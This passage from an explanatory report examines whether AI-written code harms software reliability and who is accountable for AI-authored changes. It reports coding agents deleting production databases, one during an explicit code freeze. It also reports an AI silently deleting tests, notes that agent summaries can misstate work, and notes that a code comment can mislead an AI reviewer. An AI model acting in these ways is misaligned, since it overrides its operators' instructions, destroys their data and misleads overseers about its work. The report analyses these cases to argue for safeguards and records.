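For customers, the most direct measure of reliability is how often services go down. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a tracker of significant outages at four large internet infrastructure providers (Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare). The tracker lists 63 outages since 2020, 19 of them in 2026. The previous six years averaged about seven a year, so 2026 had more than twice the usual number with several weeks still to go. This looks like a real deterioration, unless the tracker's compilers recorded recent outages more thoroughly than old ones. The cause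 can't be determined from these counts. Woodruff notes that changes trigger most outages, which fits with more changes bringing more outages, but the providers have also been expanding very quickly to meet demand for AI.

### Are AI-written changes worse?

If AI-written code is making software less reliable, AI-written changes should contain more faults than human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 open-source changes labelled as AI-assisted with 150 that it treated as human-written. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, automated review tools found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted changes, with an average of 10.83 per change compared with 6.45 in the others.

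The gap was widest for readability, where AI changes had more than three times as many issues as human-written ones. AI changes also had about 75% more logic and correctness problems and roughly 50% more security problems, both of which could cause failures. Human-written changes had more spelling mistakes and were slightly harder to test.

Automated review tools reported these issues, and nobody checked how many would have caused a failure. The severity ratings suggest that many would not. The tools reported 341 critical issues per 100 AI changes and 240 per 100 human ones. If the ratings were right, the average human-written change to these projects would contain more than two critical faults, and the projects would hardly run.

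CodeRabbit also counted issues per change, and AI tends to write bigger changes. If the AI changes in its sample were 51% longer, the difference Faros found in its 2026 data, they would have only about 11% more issues per line. This calculation mixes two datasets, so it shows only that size could account for most of the gap. The "human" group may also include AI-assisted changes, because developers often use AI without labelling the result. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

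Another approach is to track how often code is modified after it is written. Researchers at Concordia University found in 2026 that developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, which counts against the idea that agents' work needs constant repair. But people also leave code alone because nobody uses it or understands it well enough to change it. A modification can also be a sign of success, as when developers extend a popular feature. To measure reliability this way, researchers would have to separate bug fixes from other edits.

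None of this evidence comes close to showing that AI-written changes cause three times as many incidents as human ones. It is compatible with AI-written code being either somewhat worse or about as good but submitted in larger pieces that get less attention.

### Agents that deleted databases

Statistics are less necessary when an agent visibly does the damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, which holds the data a live product depends on. Woodruff notes that this happened during an explicit code freeze.

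The missing check was on permissions. The deletion went through, so the freeze was evidently only an instruction to the agent, not a block enforced by the database. An agent may ignore or misinterpret an instruction, but a block would have made the deletion fail whatever the agent decided. An agent that doesn't need to write to a live database during a freeze shouldn't have credentials that allow it.

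In April 2026 another agent deleted a start-up's production database and all the backups of its storage volumes. According to Woodruff, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to an API (an interface through which one program gives commands to another). An engineer monitoring the agent could not have noticed and intervened in that time. The start-up needed at least one backup that the agent's credentials couldn't reach. A delay before permanent deletion would also have helped, because somebody could then have cancelled the deletion.

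Code review and tests, however thorough, would not have stopped either database deletion. They check proposed code changes before the merge, and an agent that sends a command straight to a live system bypasses that check.

People delete production databases by accident too. An engineer with the same access could have done the same damage with one mistaken command, and the same safeguards would have protected the company. But an AI agent can run hundreds of commands in the time a person takes to run a few, and it may try a drastic one to get past an obstacle where a nervous engineer would stop and ask a colleague.

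Two cases can't show how common such accidents are, because nobody publishes how many agents have access to live data and leave it intact. But there have been others. Gene Kim, a software researcher who wrote the foreword to DORA's report and is enthusiastic about coding with AI, lists deleted production data among the problems he has seen or experienced, along with tests that an AI silently deleted.

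### Amazon's outages in March 2026

It is much harder to tell what part AI played when a fault in the code brings a service down. The *Financial Times* linked outages at Amazon's retail business in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. According to Woodruff, Amazon replied that none of the outages resulted from AI-written code.

Both statements could be true. Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks a model how to speed up the checkout, and it recommends a setting that is wrong for this system. She enters it herself, and the checkout fails. AI assisted with that change but wrote none of its code. The same would be true if a person wrote a faulty change and an AI reviewer approved it.

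Whether a model wrote the faulty code or an engineer followed a model's bad advice affects what the company should fix. In the first case it should look at its review and tests, and in the second it should ask why the engineer couldn't or didn't check the advice. A newspaper that counts every AI-assisted change will find more AI incidents than a company that counts only AI-written code, and a company that sells AI tools has a reason to prefer the narrower definition. Undo's survey used a looser definition than either, because the leaders who answered it decided for themselves what "linked" meant.

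### The Microsoft 365 outage

In November 2026 a much larger outage set off the same argument. On 12 November Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working for customers around the world and took almost 24 hours to recover fully. The next day the American aviation regulator, the FAA, stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. By Woodruff's count, seven organisations had major outages within five days.

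Microsoft's case is the best documented. In July the company had installed a custom Windows fix on its gateway servers, which carry customers' connections to Exchange Online. The fix contained a fault. Under heavy load, tasks on a server would queue for the same lock, which lets only one task proceed at a time, until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

The fix had passed its load tests, but Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the queueing is worse on machines with more cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

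The outage began when three ordinary conditions coincided. About 15 hours earlier, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to Exchange Online's gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Then American working hours reached their peak, and servers began to lock up. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes how an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours.

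Almost every check in the usual sequence missed this fault. The load test could not trigger it on the machines it used. A staged release and months of monitoring found nothing because the conditions that trigger the fault never arose. Rollback didn't help because Microsoft's tools for quickly undoing changes were designed for recent ones, and this change was months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they restarted.

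Many people suspected AI. On 13 November, while some customers were still waiting for service, Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*) and blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade. Two days later, Microsoft's preliminary report traced the outage to the July fix and attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated fault. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance.

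Accounts normally change while engineers are still investigating, and there is no evidence that Microsoft was wrong about AI. But the company publicly ruled out AI before publishing the cause it eventually settled on. The most natural reading of its statement is that no agent took a harmful action during the incident. That leaves open whether a programmer had AI's help with the July fix, which would be ordinary in 2026.

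Woodruff accepts the denial and argues that the November failures show how fragile software already was when people wrote, reviewed and tested it in the old way. In Woodruff's view, AI is now adding code to systems that nobody fully understands, faster than anyone can read it. The worry is reasonable, though Woodruff concedes that the risk is still emerging and that critics can fairly ask for one outage that AI-written code demonstrably caused. The FAA's failure illustrates other possible causes. The agency reported that a flood of connection attempts had made old network equipment unstable, and it was still looking for the root cause days later.

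### What it would take to blame AI for an outage

To attribute an outage to AI, investigators first have to find the change that introduced the fault, which can be difficult when the fault lies dormant for months or when several changes merge close together. They then have to find out who or what wrote the faulty lines. A codebase's history shows whose account submitted a change, but a developer can submit an agent's code under her name, and by the time of the outage several people and agents may have edited the same function. The company therefore has to record AI's involvement at the time. Useful records would include the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, and who or what reviewed the result.

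With those records, investigators could tell whether AI wrote the fault, approved it, gave an engineer bad advice, or acted directly on the live system. They could also tell whether AI prolonged the outage by suggesting a wrong cause. Such mistakes are apparently common, since 93% of the leaders in Undo's survey said an AI hallucination had led to a mistaken diagnosis.

Even a complete record wouldn't show that a failure happened because of AI. If a model wrote the code in Microsoft's July fix, a human programmer might easily have made the same mistake, and the load tests would still have missed it. Sometimes the details give good reason to blame AI, as with the agent that deleted a database during a freeze, which most engineers would have known not to do. But the only way to judge an ordinary coding mistake is to compare how often AI and people make it.

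Answering this question requires a study that compares many AI-written changes with human-written ones of similar size and risk. Developers tend to give agents the easier jobs, which makes agents look safe, so the fairest design would randomly assign suitable tasks to a person or an agent. Researchers would then count incidents both per change and in total, because a company could have safer changes and still have more outages if it makes more of them.

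The study would need about 46,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in the incident rate, and about 250,000 to detect a 20% rise. These figures assume a starting rate of 0.17%, which comes from one part of Meta in 2023. Only the biggest software companies make that many changes in a reasonable time, and many of them sell AI.

It would also have to run for a long time. The fault in Microsoft's July fix lay dormant for more than three months, so a check of the two weeks after each change, like the one by He and colleagues, would have missed it.

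## Who is answerable when AI wrote, reviewed and approved a change?

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the online shop's payment code on a Friday, and an AI reviewer approves the change. The shop requires every change to have a named owner, so the system records Priya as the owner. She is the engineer who gave the agent the task and merged the change without opening a file. Over the weekend, the shop charges 3,000 customers twice because their first payments were slow to go through.

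"Who is responsible?" can mean who can explain a faulty change, who could have stopped it, who must repair the damage, or who is legally liable. When AI wrote, reviewed and approved the change, each of these questions has a different answer, so knowing that AI wrote the fault doesn't settle who has to answer for it.

### Four questions about one change

Priya can't explain the change, because she knows only what she asked for. The agent will produce an explanation if someone asks, but by Monday it may be in a new session with only the code, and it would have to guess at its earlier reasons like any other reader. If the company kept the original session, an engineer could probably work out what went wrong.

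Several parties could have stopped the change. The AI reviewer could have blocked it, and Priya could have read it or declined to merge it. Whoever decided that an AI approval is enough for payment code, perhaps a manager who has never heard of this change, could also have stopped it.

The engineer on call that weekend has to revert the change, and finance staff have to send out refunds, although none of them did anything wrong.

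Legally, the shop owes its customers their money back, regardless of who or what wrote the code. It might try to recover the cost from the AI vendor, but vendors' contracts usually limit that. Priya could get into trouble with her employer, but she wouldn't normally owe the customers anything.

When people wrote the code, the same person was often the answer to most of these questions. The author could explain the change, could have held it back, and was usually the best person to fix it. When an agent writes the code, the shop's records still contain one name, Priya's, but she can't explain the change and isn't the one repairing it.

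### What reviewers ask of the person behind a change

Reviewers seem to care most about explanation and repair. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through GitHub projects and LinkedIn. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

Survey respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For code restructuring that was supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a person's change and 20% an AI-written one. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. Few would accept security-sensitive changes from either (8% and 5%). The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps suggest, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and specified *human* explanation.

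Before starting to review an AI-written change, 67% of respondents wanted it to pass its tests, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code afterwards. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria to all changes.

Their main complaint was about the work left to reviewers. 78% had seen more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. One respondent wrote that the arrangement is unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour." The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer has to do when a change looks finished but nobody has explained it, tested it properly or agreed to look after it.

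Many respondents accepted AI-written code if the person submitting it understood the change, had checked it and would answer questions. Of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 61% said this was what mattered.

These volunteers are describing their own standards, and practice may be looser. In the GitHub data that Duma and colleagues studied, most agent-written changes had no recorded review.

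### What open-source projects require

Many open-source projects have started writing down such expectations. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 245 of them, about 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
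|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Accountability appears in fewer than half of the policies. Some projects may think it too obvious to write down, but it may not be obvious to a contributor who relies on an agent.

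The compiler project LLVM has one of the stricter policies that still allow AI. Contributors must read everything a model generates before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers from posting comments that no person has checked. The stated reason is to protect maintainers' time, since a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it.

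Fedora is a widely used version of Linux. Its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, published by Brooks, allows AI to help reviewers but not to be the "sole or final arbiter" of a substantive or subjective judgement on a contribution. Automated tests are exempt from this restriction. If an automated system accepts a contribution, the person who authorised the action is accountable.

Priya's change would break both policies. However, Fedora's rule leaves some doubt about who authorised it. Priya pressed the button, but somebody else set up the system so that an AI approval was enough.

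### The Linux kernel and its AI label

The Linux kernel's developers have long required a "Signed-off-by" line on each change. By adding it, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

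The certificate covers the right to contribute the code, not whether the code works. The kernel's separate review requirement does more to prevent faults, but a signature can't prove that anyone did the review.

For part of 2026, the kernel also required a label for AI use. At first the label named the model, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names advertised software companies for free and gave developers little information. Corbet added that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before applying changes. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* adopted the shorter form.

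Some developers wanted to drop the label because the data was poor and nobody had a clear use for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the email thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that it was already useful for many changes to his parts of the kernel. By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the label, although developers believed AI use was far more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. By November the kernel's rules no longer included the requirement.

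LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious faults turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote them. This loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because so many AI-written changes went unlabelled that a missing label never showed that a person had written the code.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, and contributors are now advised to explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests stating which tools the contributor used, the prompts or a summary of them, which parts the tools affected and how the contributor tested the result. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, similarly argues that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use.

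Kernel developers also use AI reviewers. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they have secured a budget for Meta's models and run several models on each change to filter out problems that a model invented. The project accepts AI as author and reviewer but still requires a person to sign.

### Does an AI approval count as a second person?

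If a rule requires a second *person* to approve a change, an AI approval doesn't satisfy it. Many rules, including some for financial systems, are less explicit.

Separation of duties is the principle that no one person should be able to both make and approve a sensitive change. It guards against fraud as well as mistakes. Without it, an engineer at a bank could add a line of code that sends a penny from each payment to her own account.

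Since January 2025, financial companies in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of the same name). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is in force. According to Advisera's *Article 17*, companies must have ways to ensure, for all software changes, "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them.

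Because the rule refers to "functions" and doesn't mention a second person, a bank could argue that an AI reviewer run by its risk department is an independent approving function. That argument is much weaker if the developers who write the changes also choose the reviewer's model and write its instructions, because one of them could then weaken the reviewer and put a harmful change through alone. An AI reviewer that developers can't configure gives some protection, though they might still mislead it with a comment in the code.

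PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data. If a company relies on manual code review, the standard requires someone other than the author to review the code and management to approve the result. An AI reviewer can't fill either role. But the standard also allows automated checks for security flaws, so it doesn't require a person to read every change.

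Some companies avoid the question. Meta's RADAR, for example, never approves code that falls under America's Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

Agents also make it harder to say who the first person is. If the agent counts as the author of the payment change, Priya could serve as the independent reviewer. But if Priya counts as the author because she gave the agent the task, no second person was involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that this choice can reverse a study's conclusion. In its GitHub data, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if those developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors.

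Fedora and LLVM both treat the human contributor as the author. That is also the safer choice for a bank, because the person who instructs an agent can tell it to do something dishonest.

### What EU law requires of software makers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the new rules into national law. Until then, the 1985 directive still applies.

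Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Human approval is therefore no defence in itself, and review protects the maker only by preventing defects. If an app's faulty update destroys a customer's family photos, the maker may have to pay whether or not an engineer reviewed the update.

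The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shop's double charges would fall under contract and consumer law. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

A court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Records of a change may help a claimant, but a company that kept none will find it harder to show that its software wasn't at fault.

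The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for connected products, including software, and is only partly in effect. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, sending a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess security risks, regularly test and review their products' security, and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product.

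The act places these duties on the manufacturer and doesn't require a person to read each change. A company may use AI reviewers to meet these duties, but it can't transfer them to the AI. The 24-hour deadline is also a practical reason to have someone who understands the code, because a company whose engineers have never read the faulty part may struggle to tell the authorities what happened.

### Records that make people answerable

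A record that contains only "Owner: Priya" doesn't answer most of the questions about the payment change. More useful records would be these:

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Who can explain the change? | The original request, the agent's session, and the model and its version |
| Who could have stopped it? | Each approval, the exact version approved, and who made that approval sufficient |
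| Who must repair it? | The team that looks after the code now, and who is on call |
| Who is legally liable? | Contracts, release dates, the risk assessment, and who accepted the remaining risk |

The record should show exactly which version the reviewer approved, because an agent may keep editing the code after approval. If it does, the record should make it obvious that the approval doesn't cover the later edits.

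The company should also keep the evidence the reviewer saw, such as test results, unresolved comments and the specification, if there was one. If the AI reviewer warned about double charges and the warning was on Priya's screen, she ignored it, but if the system hid the warning behind a green tick, whoever designed the screen is more responsible.

The kernel developers had little use for model names, but a company may find them useful. If it learns that one version of a model often mishandles repeated payments, it can search for other changes written by that version. Companies can also collect this information more reliably, because the agents run on company accounts and software can log the model version automatically, whereas the kernel developers had to rely on thousands of contributors to label their own work.

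An agent's summary of what it did isn't enough, because it may be wrong or make the work sound more deliberate than it was. The raw commands and test output are better evidence, provided the company stores them where the agent can't edit them. Without the raw output, nobody can check the summary later, as happened with some results in Song's experiment.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes a "stewardship trace" that records what AI generated, what a person revised, which checks were run, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. The kernel's rules for AI-assisted bug fixes similarly require the assistant to state what it could not build or test. That statement may be the most useful part of the record, because it shows a reviewer where to look first.

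### Should a person have to approve every change?

A rule that a person must approve every change gives Priya a reason to look at the code, since colleagues will ask her about it later. She may also have information the AI reviewer lacks, such as how often customers retry slow payments. The rule also keeps the shop from merging more code than its engineers are willing to answer for.

But she needs time to read it. Suppose agents send Priya 40 changes a day and she needs ten minutes to understand each one. Reviewing them all takes six hours and forty minutes, which leaves little time for the rest of her job. If her manager also judges her by how much she merges, she will probably start approving changes without reading them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled their extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment. Automation bias adds to the problem,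 because the AI reviewer has already approved each change.

In that situation, the signature mostly determines who gets blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its designers. Priya's signature could likewise protect the manager who gave her 40 changes a day.

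A person who approves a change without reviewing it can also make software less safe, because colleagues who see both an AI approval and a human one may think the change has passed two checks and look less carefully themselves.

Requiring approvers to explain the change in writing might once have solved this, but a model can now write the explanation. It is harder to fake answers to live questions, which is a good reason for LLVM's rule that contributors must be able to answer them. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a change with a planted fault, using a safeguard to keep it from going live. If nobody ever rejects these changes, the approvals are a formality.

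Mandatory approval is therefore worth having where the company gives approvers enough time and lets them refuse without penalty. Payment code surely warrants both. Where the company won't pay for the time, an accurate record would be better than a false signature. The company could record that no person read the change and that the head of payments had agreed to let software approve changes of this kind.

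The head of payments wouldn't have read the change either, but she chose which changes could skip human review, and after the double charges she can require it for payment code.
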